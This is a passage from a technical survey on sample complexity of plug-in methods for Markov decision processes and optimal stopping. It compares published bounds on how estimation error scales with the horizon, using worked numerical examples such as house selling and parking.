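2. Solve the estimated version of this altered model. The samples drawn at s play no part in the solution, so its values are independent of those samples, and the usual inequalities apply again.
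3. If u equals the value of s in the original estimated model, the altered model gives every other state its original estimated value too.
4. Nobody knows this u in advance, so repeat the argument for a grid of candidates. A wrong u changes the other values by no more than the error in u, so the nearest grid point is close enough.

The altered models appear only in the proof, and the planner never solves them. The grid has about 1/(1 − γ)² points, or 10,000 at γ = 0.99. The logarithm of that number is about 9, far below the 6,931 needed to cover all policies.

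The resulting theorem guarantees a policy loss of at most ε with about 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples per pair, for any ε up to 1/√(1 − γ). It holds for any method of solving the estimated model, but the solution has to be precise. If the policy falls slightly short of the estimated model's optimum, the guaranteed loss grows by up to 9/(1 − γ) times the shortfall, which is 900 times at γ = 0.99. Solving the model more precisely takes more computing time but doesn't require more data.

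Variance-reduced Q-value iteration, a method by Sidford and colleagues that never builds a model, had reached the same rate two years earlier for ε up to 1. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the plug-in method had appeared to need more data because the earlier proofs were weak, not because building a model wastes data.

### Guarantees for smaller samples

A theorem that holds only for small ε applies only when the sample is large. At γ = 0.99, Agarwal and colleagues' limit of ε = 10 corresponds to 10,000 samples per pair. With 1,000 samples, the same formula would give a loss of about 32 out of a possible 100, which is still informative, but their theorem does not cover this case.

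Li and colleagues extended the guarantee to the whole range of ε, up to 1/(1 − γ). The guarantee now applies from about 1/(1 − γ) samples per pair, or 100 at γ = 0.99. With fewer samples, the formula's bound on the loss exceeds the largest possible value, so it holds trivially.

To get this result, they changed the method slightly. One version breaks ties by adding a small random amount to each reward before solving the estimated model. If two policies are almost equally good in the estimated model, a tiny change at one state can switch the planner from one to the other, and the dead-end argument then fails for the policy even though it works for the values. The random amounts make it very likely that one policy is clearly the best, so a close enough grid point leads to the same policy. The other version leaves the rewards unchanged and accepts an approximately optimal policy in the estimated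 model. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues point out that the randomised method is, strictly speaking, no longer certainty equivalence.

Li and colleagues needed no such change for problems with a fixed number of periods T, where the transition probabilities may differ from period to period. In these problems, the plain plug-in policy achieves the best possible rate over the whole range of ε. The total number of samples grows as T⁴, one power more than in the discounted problem, because each period's transition probabilities must be estimated separately.

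Zurek and Chen (2024), in *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs*, showed that the perturbation is unnecessary in discounted problems too. Their main subject is problems without discounting, and the techniques they developed for very long horizons also cover the unmodified discounted method at every sample size. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound is

policy loss ≤ (1/(1 − γ))·√((span of V* + span of V̂ + 1)/n)

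The span is the difference between the highest and lowest state values. V* denotes the optimal values, and V̂ here denotes the plug-in policy's values in the estimated model. Neither span can exceed 1/(1 − γ), and substituting that maximum gives the familiar rate.

| Result for policies | Largest ε covered | At γ = 0.99 with 10,000 states | Smallest n covered in that example | Change to the plug-in method |
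|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues (2013) | 1/√((1 − γ)S) | 0.1 | 100,000,000 | None |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 1/√(1 − γ) | 10 | 10,000 | None |
| Li and colleagues | 1/(1 − γ) | 100 | 100 | Perturbed rewards or an approximate optimum |
| Zurek and Chen | 1/(1 − γ) | 100 | 100 | None |

The figures again leave out constants and logarithms. All four results have the same rate, but the range of sample sizes for which it had been proved changed over the decade.

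Zurek and Chen's bound is much stronger in problems where the spans are small. In the two-condition machine, a good machine is worth only 0.91 more than a worn one, and about 0.83 more in the estimated model with a wear probability of 0.2. The formula gives about 270 samples for ε = 10, compared with 10,000 under the general rate. When the spans stay small as γ rises, n grows only with the square of the effective horizon. With perturbed rewards, Zurek and Chen can replace the span in the estimated model with the span of the plug-in policy's real values, which is easier to bound in some problems.

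### An average over sampled worlds

Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues derived the cubic rate without using one-step variances. Their proof gives perhaps the clearest explanation of why the errors do not compound over the horizon.

Suppose a problem lasts T periods, and the owner draws N samples of the next state for each combination of state, action and period. Picking one sample for each combination produces a model without randomness, in which taking a given action in a given state and period always leads to the sampled next state. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues call such a model a world. With two states, two actions, three periods and three samples for each combination, there are 3¹², or 531,441, worlds.

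For any policy, the value in the estimated model is exactly the average of its values in all these worlds. Each world is one complete draw of how things might have gone, so a fixed policy's expected return there equals its true value. Many worlds use the same samples, but one can sort them into batches of N worlds that share no samples. Each batch then averages N independent returns between 0 and T, and this average is off by about T/√N. Hoeffding showed in 1963 that the usual bound on large errors still holds after averaging over many such batches, even if the batches depend on one another.

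The estimated value of a fixed policy therefore satisfies the same error bound as an average of N independent runs of the real process. With N fixed, that bound grows in proportion to T, not T². A chain of a thousand estimated transitions is no more of a problem than a thousand random transitions of the real process, and the return lies between 0 and the maximum in both cases.

In the discounted problem, the transition probabilities are the same in every period, so any sample can be used in any period. Some worlds therefore use the same sample twice and may give a biased value. The share of such worlds shrinks as n grows, and the proof bounds their influence separately. A world without repeats uses a new sample of each pair in every period of the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99, 10,000 samples per pair are enough for about 100 separate worlds of 100 periods. The average of 100 independent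 returns between 0 and 100 has a standard deviation of at most 5, which agrees with the refined count for ε = 10.

The proof needs only the total discounted return to be bounded, so single rewards can be large. The theorem covers all values of ε, but it matches the best possible rate only when δ, the permitted probability of failure, is very small. At ordinary confidence levels, its guarantee is much weaker than the others because of the allowance for worlds that use a sample twice. For the ten-condition machine with γ = 0.99, ε = 10 and δ = 0.05, this allowance brings the requirement to about 217 million samples per pair. The part of the formula that contains δ, which accounts for errors in every policy at once, would need only about 14 million, and it becomes the larger of the two only when δ is below about 10⁻⁷⁶.

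### The rare exit

Azar and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on the cubic rate in the worst case. Their example is an option that pays 1 per period until it ends and nothing afterwards. They set its chance of ending each period close to (1 − γ)/3, so it typically lasts about three times the effective horizon.

At γ = 0.99, the chance of ending is 0.337 percent per period, and the option is worth 75. In a second version of the problem, set up for ε = 1, the chance is 0.300 percent and the option is worth 77.1. A method that estimates the value to within 1 in both versions must distinguish between them. Adding a safe alternative worth 76 turns this into a decision problem. The right choice then depends on which version is true, and the wrong choice loses about 1 in value.

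The two chances differ by about 11 percent. The number of endings in a sample has a standard deviation of about the square root of its mean, so the difference equals one standard deviation when the sample has about 86 endings. An ending occurs once in 297 periods on average, so observing that many takes roughly 25,600 periods. Choosing correctly with high confidence takes several times as many periods.

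In general, estimating a rate to within a given percentage takes a certain number of events, whatever the rate is. The events here become rarer as the horizon grows, at about one per 1/(1 − γ) periods. With ε as a share of the largest possible value, this gives

n ≈ 1/((1 − γ)ε²)

Measured in reward units, the same ε is 1/(1 − γ) times as large, so the formula becomes 1/((1 − γ)³ε²), the rate that the plug-in method achieves. In the full proof, every action in every starting state leads to its own option of this kind. Samples of one option give no information about the others, so the total number of samples must also grow with the number of state-action pairs.

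The argument makes no assumption about how a method uses its observations, so it also applies to methods that build no model and to methods that account carefully for uncertainty. The data do not contain the necessary information until enough endings have occurred. At this level, the plug-in policy needs more data at longer horizons because of the problem itself, and replacing the policy would not remove that need.

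Azar and colleagues state their lower bound for estimating the optimal values, while Agarwal and colleagues cite it, together with a result by Sidford and colleagues, for the corresponding claim about policies. The upper and lower bounds also match only in their powers and general form. Apart from the logarithms, the explicit constants in the 2012 version differ by a factor of about 550,000, so two methods can both be called "optimal" even if one needs far less data than the other.

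The rare exit also shows which feature makes a problem hard at long horizons. For a single uncertain state, the identity gives the approximate standard deviation of the value error as γ times the number of discounted visits times the standard deviation of the next state's value, divided by √n. With γ = 0.99 and n = 10,000:

| Case | Standard deviation of the next state's value | Discounted visits | Standard deviation of the value error |
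|---|---|---|---|
| Crude count | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Rare exit, with a 0.337 percent chance of ending | 4.3 | 75 | 3.2 |
| Two-condition machine | 0.27 | 91 | 0.25 |

No real problem can have the numbers in the first row, because they would put the variance of the return above its maximum possible value. For the rare exit, the variance is a sizeable fraction of that maximum. It is a very small fraction for the machine, because wearing out loses less than one period's reward.

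### The distribution of the error in large samples

The results so far are upper and lower bounds. Chen, Isik and Milz (2026), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Dynamic Programming in Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control*, instead work out the distribution of the error in the estimated optimal value as the sample grows. In their setting, the unknown is the distribution of a random disturbance, such as daily demand. The decision-maker has N observations of it, uses the same ones for every state and action, and minimises costs. With V now standing for the optimal values, the result is

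√N·(V̂ − V) → (I − γL)⁻¹ Z

Z is the normally distributed one-step noise from evaluating the estimated Bellman equation at the true values, so it includes no feedback from errors in later periods. L averages over next states under the true optimal policy, so (I − γL)⁻¹ counts discounted visits, as in the error identity. To this order of accuracy, searching for the best policy adds no error, and the estimated optimal value behaves like the estimated value of a fixed policy.

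The theorem requires the states, actions and disturbances to lie in bounded, closed sets, and costs and transitions to vary smoothly enough with the state and the action. If a state has several optimal actions, they must all lead to the same cost and next state for each disturbance. The hardest condition to check is that errors in later values must feed back into the Bellman equation in a nearly linear way. This holds when there are finitely many states and actions and a single optimal policy, and in some continuous problems where random noise smooths the transitions.

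An example from the same work shows errors averaging out. After the first period, the process alternates between two states forever. The cost in one state is a random quantity equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the cost in the other is the negative of that same quantity. If the quantity's sample average is too high, the estimated cost of one state is too high and that of the other is too low by the same amount. The variance of the estimated total cost, multiplied by N, is only 1.25 at γ = 0.99 and stays close to that however long the horizon. If the two costs had the same sign, the errors would add up in every period, and the figure at γ = 0.99 would be about 9,800.

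Chen, Isik and Milz apply the theorem to a fishery-like harvesting problem and to a shop that orders stock. The shop's best policy is to restore its stock to a fixed level every day. That level is a percentile of daily demand, and which percentile depends on the costs of ordering, holding stock and keeping customers waiting. Since the stock returns to the same level each day, the same one-step error recurs each day and the errors don't cancel. The standard deviation of the estimated total cost is proportional to 1/((1 − γ)√N). The total cost also grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), so the error as a percentage of the total cost hardly changes with the horizon.

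They compare this with a method that picks the stock level with the lowest average cost across N complete demand histories. At γ = 0.9, the variance of the estimated cost is 19 times as large under dynamic programming, and by the same formula, 199 times as large at γ = 0.99. The comparison is uneven, though, because each complete history contains many days of demand, while the dynamic programming method uses only N days in all.

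The theorem describes only the estimated cost, but the shop's cost formula also gives the loss from following the plug-in policy. In the paper's numerical example, ordering a unit costs 1, holding it for a day costs 1, and a day's delay for a customer costs 4. Demand varies between 0 and 6 units. The best stock level is the 78th percentile of demand at γ = 0.9 and just under the 80th at γ = 0.99, so the decision hardly changes. If the shop starts empty and estimates the percentile from 100 days of demand, the expected loss is about 0.2 out of a total cost of 43 at γ = 0.9 and about 2 out of 419 at γ = 0.99, or roughly 0.5 percent in both cases. The loss also falls in proportion to 1/N, faster than the error in the estimated cost, because a small mistake near the best level adds very little to the cost.

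A limit theorem of this kind keeps the discount factor fixed as the sample size goes to infinity. It does not establish how large the sample must be for the normal approximation to be good. When an exit is rare, the approximation cannot be good until the sample contains a fair number of exits.

The limit also changes when a state has several optimal actions with different consequences. The planner then picks whichever of them looks best in the sample. The minimum over these actions remains in the limiting equation, so the limiting distribution need not be normal or have a mean of zero. The one-state problem of Mannor and colleagues, with two equally good actions, is an example that uses rewards instead of costs. The upward bias in its estimated value shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations, so cutting the bias to a tenth takes a hundred times as much data.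 With a single best action, the bias eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

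## The case from optimal stopping that very few samples can be enough

The general theory of the previous section requires a number of samples that grows with the cube of the effective horizon. Someone selling a single house could never collect that many, because the seller has to turn down every offer used as data. Russo and colleagues prove that such a seller needs far less data. In their model, a plug-in seller with an effective horizon of a million periods can learn enough from about two hundred offers, and sometimes from one.

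### The seller's threshold

The seller receives one offer per period, drawn independently from the same distribution. The seller either accepts the offer, which ends the process, or rejects it for good. The seller discounts the price by γ per period.

Suppose first that the seller knows the distribution. After every rejection the seller is back in the same position, so the value of carrying on is always the same number S. The best rule is to accept the first offer of at least S. Carrying on means waiting one period and then having the better of the new offer and S, which gives the Bellman equation

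S = γ·E[max(X, S)]

Equivalently, (1 − γ)·S = γ·E[excess of X over S], where the excess is zero if the offer X is below S. The left side is the seller's loss from waiting one period, and the right side is the expected gain from seeing one more offer. S is also the value of the whole problem to a fully informed seller at the start.

The plug-in seller doesn't know the distribution and uses the explore-then-commit scheme. The seller rejects the first N offers, using them to estimate the distribution, and then accepts the first later offer that reaches the calculated threshold. Russo and colleagues call the procedure naive and acknowledge that more refined ones exist, but they want to know how well the crude version performs.

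They assume that the offers have a density proportional to

exp(−|x − θ|^α)

The seller has to estimate only the location θ, which is the centre of the distribution. The width is fixed, and the seller already knows α, which sets how fast the tails thin out. With α = 2 the density is a normal curve, with α = 1 the tails are exponential, and below 1 they are heavier still.

### How many offers are enough

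Write h for the effective horizon and log for the natural logarithm. For α above 1, there is a critical number of offers:

critical N = [(log h)^(1 − 1/α) / log log h]²

If N grows with the horizon h but more slowly than this, the relative loss tends to 1/2. If N grows faster than this but more slowly than h, the relative loss tends to 0. N must grow more slowly than h only so that the seller doesn't spend a fixed share of the horizon watching. For α from 1/2 to 1, a single observation is enough for the relative loss to tend to 0. The lower limit of 1/2 is a technical condition, and Russo and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for every positive α.

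Watching (log h)² offers is enough for any of these distributions. That comes to 48 offers for an effective horizon h of a thousand, 191 for a million and 429 for a billion.

The exponent 1 − 1/α rises with α, so distributions with lighter tails need more data. This is surprising because heavier tails make the location harder to estimate. However, they also make errors in the estimate less harmful, and this effect is stronger. One sentence in the paper describes the critical number as decreasing in α, but the formula and the proofs imply that it increases.

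### Normal offers over a million periods

Suppose offers are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and γ = 1 − 10⁻⁶. Each offer can be thought of as the price minus what the house is worth to the seller, so an average offer brings no gain. The correct threshold is 4.12. The table shows the consequences of committing to the wrong mean.

| Error in the estimated mean | Threshold | Average number of offers until a sale | Average accepted offer | Relative loss |
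|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.18 | 1,400 | 3.45 | 16% |
| −0.5 | 3.65 | 7,600 | 3.89 | 6% |
| 0 | 4.12 | 53,000 | 4.34 | 0 |
| +0.5 | 4.60 | 469,000 | 4.80 | 21% |
| +1 | 5.08 | 5,200,000 | 5.26 | 79% |

A seller who underestimates the mean sells early and a little too cheaply. With an error of −0.5, the accepted price is about 10 percent too low, but the sale comes so much sooner that discounting takes away less than 1 percent of the price instead of 5 percent. An error of +0.5 raises the price by about 10 percent, but discounting then takes away 32 percent. With an error of +1, the seller waits for offers that come once in five million periods, which is five times the effective horizon.

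How much a given error matters depends only weakly on the horizon:

| Effective horizon | Correct threshold | Loss if the mean is overestimated by 0.5 | Loss if the mean is underestimated by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.44 | 13% | 6.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.12 | 21% | 6.3% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 5.41 | 27% | 5.7% |

An overestimate causes a larger loss as the horizon grows, as the folklore about compounding predicts, but a horizon a million times as long only about doubles the loss. The loss grows this slowly even though the error cannot average out over time, since the same mistaken mean shifts the forecast for every future offer in the same direction.

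The mean of 191 standard normal offers has a standard error of 0.07. An error of that size in either direction causes a loss of about a quarter of 1 percent, and passing up the 191 offers adds another 0.02 percent. With smaller samples, the loss averaged over the possible samples is about 3 percent for sixteen offers, 12 percent for four and 30 percent for one. Watching for longer than 191 periods would help slightly, up to about 700 periods, where the total loss is about 0.14 percent.

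### Where the critical number comes from

The calculation behind the theorem compares two waiting times. When the horizon is long, the correct threshold is roughly θ + (log h)^(1/α), and an offer exceeds it with probability roughly α·log h/h. A fully informed seller therefore expects to wait about h/(α·log h) periods. The effective horizon is longer than this by a factor of α·log h, which is the seller's margin for error. In the normal example, the seller expects to wait 53,000 periods out of a million, so the margin is about 19.

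Overestimating the location by ε raises the threshold by about ε. In this part of the tail, the higher threshold multiplies the expected wait by about exp(ε·α·(log h)^(1 − 1/α)). The margin is used up when this factor reaches the order of log h, which happens at

critical ε = log log h / [α·(log h)^(1 − 1/α)]

If the overestimate stays above this size by a fixed proportion, the expected wait keeps growing relative to the horizon, discounting removes almost all of the price's value, and the relative loss tends to 1. If the overestimate stays below this size by a fixed proportion, the seller still sells well within the horizon and the relative loss tends to 0.

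An underestimate shortens the wait and lowers the price by about ε, without the sharp loss that an overestimate can cause. The price is about (log h)^(1/α), so a fixed ε becomes a smaller share of it as the horizon grows. Russo and colleagues prove that the loss vanishes even for underestimates that grow with the horizon, as long as they grow more slowly than (log h)^(1/α).

The limit of one half follows from this asymmetry. With N observations, the error in the estimated location is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation proportional to 1/√N. When N is far below the critical number, the typical error is much larger than the critical ε, so the chance of an overestimate between 0 and the critical ε is negligible. About half of the time, the seller overestimates by more than the critical ε and loses everything. The rest of the time, the seller underestimates and loses almost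 nothing, so the average loss is about 1/2. When N is far above the critical number, nearly every overestimate is too small to do harm, and the average loss tends to 0.

These results describe the limit of an infinite horizon, and even a horizon of a million is far from it. For standard normal offers at that horizon, the critical error is almost exactly 0.5, and an overestimate of that size causes a 21 percent loss. As the error grows past this point, the loss continues to rise gradually towards total loss, and the change becomes abrupt only at far longer horizons. The critical N is an equally rough practical guide. For α = 2, the formula gives 2 offers at a horizon of a million and 2.5 at a horizon of a million million. The theorem guarantees a small loss only when N is many times larger than that, and it does not specify how many times.

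Heavier tails weaken the effect of a raised threshold. For α below 1, the density gets flatter relative to its height further out, so an offer that clears the correct threshold has a good chance of clearing a somewhat higher one. The exponent 1 − 1/α is zero at α = 1 and negative below it, so the critical ε grows with the horizon instead of shrinking. Because the error from a single observation does not grow, it almost always falls within the tolerated range at long enough horizons. At a horizon of a million, the chance that a single offer overestimates the location by more than the critical amount is about 31 percent for α = 2, 3.6 percent for α = 1 and 0.1 percent for α = 1/2.

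Simulations by Russo and colleagues with three distributions agree with this ordering. When offers follow a heavy-tailed Weibull distribution, the counterpart of α = 1/2, the plug-in policy based on one observation performs almost perfectly. With exponential or normal offers, the policy needs more observations to perform about as well.

### What the known shape contributes

About one standard normal offer in 53,000 clears the threshold of 4.12. A sample of 191 offers will almost certainly contain none that high, so it provides no direct evidence about the offers that matter most. The seller relies on the assumed formula to extrapolate from the middle of the distribution to its far tail.

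Without the formula, the seller could still build an estimated model by counting, as in the standard plug-in recipe, giving each of the 191 observed offers a probability of 1/191. In that model no offer exceeds the highest one seen, and the calculated threshold lies just below it, at about 2.7 on average. The seller then sells too early and loses about a quarter of the optimal value, roughly a hundred times as much as the seller who knows the shape loses. After watching 10,000 offers, the seller would still lose 6 or 7 percent. Because the highest observed offer rises only slowly with N, a seller who relies on counts has to watch a substantial part of the horizon.

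If the seller knows that offers are normal but has to estimate their standard deviation as well as their mean, the plug-in policy still does well, but the loss is about ten times as large as when only the mean is unknown. The threshold lies about four standard deviations above the mean, so an error in the standard deviation shifts it about four times as far as an equal error in the mean. With 191 offers, the typical error in the standard deviation is about 5 percent. An error of that size loses 3 percent of the value if the estimate is too high and just under 2 percent if it is too low. Russo and colleagues report that preliminary experiments with an unknown scale went well, though they have not proved a theorem for that case. They are more doubtful about distributions of entirely unknown form, where typical observations contain little information about the tail.

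Goldenshluger and Zeevi (2019), in *Optimal Stopping of a Random Sequence with Unknown Distribution*, considered a seller who sees n offers and does not know their distribution. Their rule uses only each offer's rank among those seen so far, without estimating the distribution. The seller rejects an initial stretch of offers, then accepts only an offer that is the best so far, later also one that is second best so far, and so on down the ranks. They choose when to make these changes to maximise the probability of accepting one of the k best offers, where k grows slowly with n. Russo and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote that paper, read it as calling plug-in methods for stopping problems into question, and they set out to test that conclusion in a more structured setting.

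Goldenshluger and Zeevi compare the accepted offer with the expected value of the highest of the n offers, which is a stricter standard than the full-information optimum. The relative shortfall of their rule still tends to zero for a broad class of distributions that includes the normal, the exponential and the uniform, and almost as fast as it could with full information. For distributions with power-law tails, they prove that no stopping rule can make this shortfall vanish. This holds even for a seller who knows the distribution exactly, so the shortfall does not come from having to learn it. With such tails, the highest offer is often far above the second highest, and no rule can reliably accept it.

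They also tested a rule built on a false model. With 100 offers drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.5, a seller who believes the range ends at 1 starts with a threshold of about 0.98. A third of offers exceed it, so the seller typically stops after about three offers, at an average price of 1.24, while the highest of the hundred averages 1.49. The rank-based rule did better, although it does worse than the threshold rule when the belief about the range is correct. This is fair evidence that a precise threshold is fragile if the model behind it is wrong. It is not evidence against estimation itself, because a plug-in seller would have raised the estimated upper limit at the first offer above 1.

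### Bounds that grow with the number of offers

A different objection comes from research on posted prices, where a seller offers each buyer in turn a price that acts as the threshold. Dütting and Kesselheim (2019), in *Posted pricing and prophet inequalities with inaccurate priors*, study a seller who sets these prices using distributions that only approximate the true ones. For each of the usual measures of distance between distributions, they derive tight bounds on the total value that the standard pricing techniques can still guarantee.

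*Contextual Learning for Stochastic Optimization* (Heuser and Kesselheim, 2025) studies sellers who learn from past sales made under varying conditions, such as different seasons. For a stopping problem with n offers, each from its own distribution, it guarantees a loss of at most n·ε, where ε is the accuracy parameter of the learned distributions. This is the traditional view of compounding errors in its simplest form, with a bound that grows in proportion to the number of offers. The guarantee for a thousand offers is a hundred times weaker than the one for ten, unless the learned distributions are a hundred times as accurate.

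As with the simulation lemma, a bound that uses only the size of the model error must depend on the horizon, even when all offers share one distribution. Suppose that one offer in a thousand is worth 100 and the rest are worth 1, and that the seller's model omits the rare offers. The total variation distance between the model and the true distribution is 0.001. With an effective horizon of 10, the omission is harmless because accepting the first offer is still the best policy. With an effective horizon of 10,000, the best policy is to wait for an offer of 100, and its expected discounted value is about 91. The plug-in seller takes the first offer, worth 1.1 on average, and loses 99 percent of the attainable value.

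The seller in this example underestimates the offers, which is supposed to be the safe direction. Underestimation does little harm in the model of Russo and colleagues because a small error in the location shifts the whole distribution slightly and cannot make the seller overlook a class of much better offers. The two kinds of result are compatible because a one-parameter family rules out most of the errors that a worst-case bound has to allow for.

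Whether a seller can tell which situation applies is partly an open question. *Prophet and Secretary at the Same Time* (2025) studies whether a rule can benefit from a distribution supplied in advance when that distribution is correct, and still earn some reward when it is wrong. The paper notes that even testing the distribution may mean turning down offers that the best policy would have accepted.

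### Exponential offers with an unknown mean

More recent work extends the result to families in which the unknown number sets the scale of the offers or the thickness of their tail. Kim, Grebennikova and Perchet (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Learning for Parametric Prophet Inequalities*, study a seller who will see n offers, without discounting, and compare the expected price with the expected highest offer. They summarise earlier results for arbitrary unknown distributions. If there are few past samples relative to n, no rule can guarantee more than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected highest offer. A seller who knows the distribution can guarantee about 74.5 percent, and coming close to that without knowing it takes a number of samples proportional to n.

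A known formula removes this barrier. In the simplest of their examples, offers are exponentially distributed with an unknown mean. The seller watches m offers, estimates the distribution, and then calculates a threshold for every remaining period by dynamic programming. For any tolerated failure probability δ, the expected price as a share of the expected highest offer is at least

(1 − δ)·(1 − estimation − watching − shortness)

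The three terms in the second bracket have the following sizes, leaving out constants:

- The estimation term is √(log(1/δ)/m).
- The watching term is m/(n·log n), the cost of letting the first m offers go.
- The shortness term is 1/log n. A seller who knows the mean faces it too, because a stopping rule cannot pick out the single highest of finitely many offers.

None of these terms grows with n if m is chosen sensibly. The bound is also multiplicative, so it limits the share of the value the seller loses, however large or small the offers are.

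The theorem requires m to grow faster than (log n)², but a single observation was enough for exponential tails in the model of Russo and colleagues. The requirements differ because the seller here has to estimate the mean offer, whereas in that model the seller has to estimate a location. At the start, the threshold is roughly log n times the mean offer, so overestimating the mean by a fraction ε raises the threshold by the same fraction and makes an acceptable offer rarer by a factor of about exp(ε·log n). This factor stays close to 1 only if ε is much smaller than 1/log n. Since ε shrinks like 1/√m, the seller needs many more than (log n)² observations. An error in the location moves the threshold by a fixed amount, however long the horizon is.

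To make the guarantee improve as fast as possible, Kim and colleagues choose a much larger m, proportional to (n·log n)^(2/3). With n at one million and δ at 5 percent, that is about 83,000 offers, ignoring any constant factor. The number of observations that is enough in the limit can be far smaller than the number that gives the best guarantee for a given n.

Their rule deliberately underestimates the offers, so it is not strictly a plug-in policy. It exploits the asymmetry between the two kinds of error by replacing the estimated mean with the lower end of a confidence interval, to keep the seller from becoming too selective.

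They obtain a similar result for offers with power-law tails, where Goldenshluger and Zeevi had shown that nobody can match the highest offer. If the chance of an offer above x falls as 1/x², a fully informed seller gets about 80 percent of the expected highest offer in the limit. The learning rule gets the same share, which no rule based only on ranks can do.

### Stopping on the last success

There is an exact result for a related problem. A driver on a one-way street passes n parking places, each free with probability p, and wants to take the last free one before the destination. The driver sees one place at a time and cannot turn back. If p is known, the best rule is to ignore all but the last k places and take the first free one among those, where k is 1/p rounded up, minus one. With p = 0.3, the driver considers only the last three places and succeeds 44 percent of the time.

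Paindaveine (2026), in *Stopping on the last success with unknown odds*, lets the driver learn p along the way. At each free place, the plug-in rule estimates p as the share of places that have been free so far and applies the best rule for that estimate. Unlike the seller in the earlier model, the driver has no separate observation phase and keeps updating the estimate. Except in trivial cases, the rule never stops in the first half of the street, so every decision to stop rests on at least n/2 observations.

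The loss here is the difference between the success probabilities of the informed driver and the plug-in driver. If p can be anything above some fixed minimum below 1/2, the largest loss is approximately

0.085/√n

when n is large. That is less than 1 percentage point for 100 places and less than 0.1 for 10,000. Paindaveine proves that no rule that lacks knowledge of p can achieve a smaller worst-case loss in the limit, not even by a constant factor. In statistical terms, the plug-in rule is asymptotically minimax optimal.

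The constant comes from the hardest case, p close to 1/2. Just above 1/2, the driver should consider only the last place, and just below it, the last two. These two policies succeed with probabilities p and 2p(1 − p), which differ near 1/2 by about the distance between p and 1/2. Write this distance as u standard errors of the estimate, or u/(2√n). The estimate falls on the wrong side of 1/2 with probability Φ(−u), the probability that a standard normal variable lies below −u. The expected loss is the product of the two, u·Φ(−u)/(2√n), which reaches its maximum of 0.085/√n at u of about 0.75. It is smaller when p is closer to 1/2 because the two policies then perform almost equally well, and smaller when p is further away because the estimate rarely falls on the wrong side. For a fixed p that is not a value at which the best policy changes, the loss falls exponentially with n.

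Continuing to learn along the whole street also reduces the worst-case loss. A driver who estimates p on the first fraction a of the street and then freezes the estimate has a worst-case loss 1/√a times that of a driver who keeps updating it. With a = 1/2, the loss is 41 percent larger.

A longer street brings more data as well as more decisions, so the loss shrinks as the street gets longer. The exception is when free places become rarer in proportion to the street's length, so that the driver can expect only a handful however long it is. The estimate of p then never becomes reliable, and Paindaveine shows that no rule, plug-in or otherwise, can close the gap to the informed driver uniformly over such cases. If the expected number of free places grows without limit, even slowly, the plug-in rule's loss tends to zero.

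## Whether the horizon dependence comes from how loss and data are counted

A seller can do well with a number of offers that barely grows with the horizon, while the general rate for discounted problems grows with the cube of the horizon. Part of this difference comes from what the seller knows in advance, and part comes from the units. The general rate is stated with loss measured in reward units and data counted in single transitions. With other units, the rate contains no power of the horizon.

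### Three powers of the horizon

Write H for the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). With S states and A actions, the total number of sampled transitions that guarantees a policy loss of at most ε reward units is about SA·H³/ε². The largest possible value is H, so a loss of ε is a share η = ε/H of it. Putting ηH in place of ε gives

SA·H³/(ηH)² = SA·H/η² transitions

Two of the three powers therefore come from allowing the same number of reward units out of a growing total. The third comes from counting single transitions. Many problems supply data in episodes, which are complete runs of H periods, such as a game or a course of treatment. Each episode contains H transitions, so the requirement becomes

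SA/η² episodes

For the machine with ten conditions and two actions, the formulas give the following figures, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Effective horizon | Transitions for a loss of at most 1 reward unit | Transitions for a loss of at most 10% of the largest value | Episodes for a loss of at most 10% of the largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 20,000,000 | 200,000 | 2,000 |
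| 1,000 | 20,000,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,000 |

At a horizon of 1,000, allowing a loss of 1 reward unit is 100 times as strict as allowing a loss of 10 percent, or 100 units, so it takes 10,000 times as many transitions.

The rare exit shows why the last column is constant. At every horizon H, H periods of data contain about a third of an ending on average, so collecting enough endings takes the same number of episodes.

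The amount of data needed also depends on why the horizon is long. Suppose an owner with a ten-year horizon starts to record the machine's condition daily instead of monthly. H and the required number of transitions both rise about thirtyfold, but the records still have to cover the same number of years. If the owner instead becomes more patient and looks a hundred years ahead, the formula requires ten times as many years of records. Even at ten years, 2,000 episodes means 2,000 machines observed for ten years each, so a requirement that looks modest when counted in episodes can still be impossible for an owner with one machine to meet.

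The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, which can raise the explicit guarantees several hundredfold. It also assumes a simulator that samples every state-action pair equally often. Real episodes visit only the states their policy leads to, so their coverage may be much poorer.

Replacing 1/(1 − γ) with H is also not enough to extend a result for discounted problems to problems that end after H periods. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Nearly Horizon-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the dead-end argument of Agarwal and colleagues does not carry over directly. In a problem with a last period, the best action depends on the time left. Without discounting, the owner of the two-condition machine should repair a worn machine if at least six periods remain, and otherwise run it to the end. Each number of remaining periods has its own list of optimal values, and the estimated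 model has to work with all of these lists.

### The question of Jiang and Agarwal

Jiang and Agarwal (2018) noted in *Open Problem* that people who work on sequential decisions regard long horizons as very challenging, yet the best theorems showed no dependence on the horizon "except at a superficial level". Jiang and Agarwal suspected that the theorems' technical assumptions had hidden the difficulty, and they asked whether anyone could prove, without those assumptions, that long horizons require more data.

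The assumption about rewards was the main suspected source of the horizon dependence. Most theorems assumed a limit on the reward in each period, equivalent after rescaling to a limit of 1/H per period. Jiang and Agarwal proposed limiting only the total reward of an episode to 1, which allows problems where the whole reward arrives at once, as in selling a house. The loss is then a share of the largest possible value.

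Existing theorems covered this wider class only after all rewards were divided by H, because a single reward can now be H times the old limit. The accuracy must then be H times as fine, which multiplies the number of episodes by H². *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) contains the same H² factor in a conversion the other way, from total rewards of at most 1 to rewards of up to 1 in each period.

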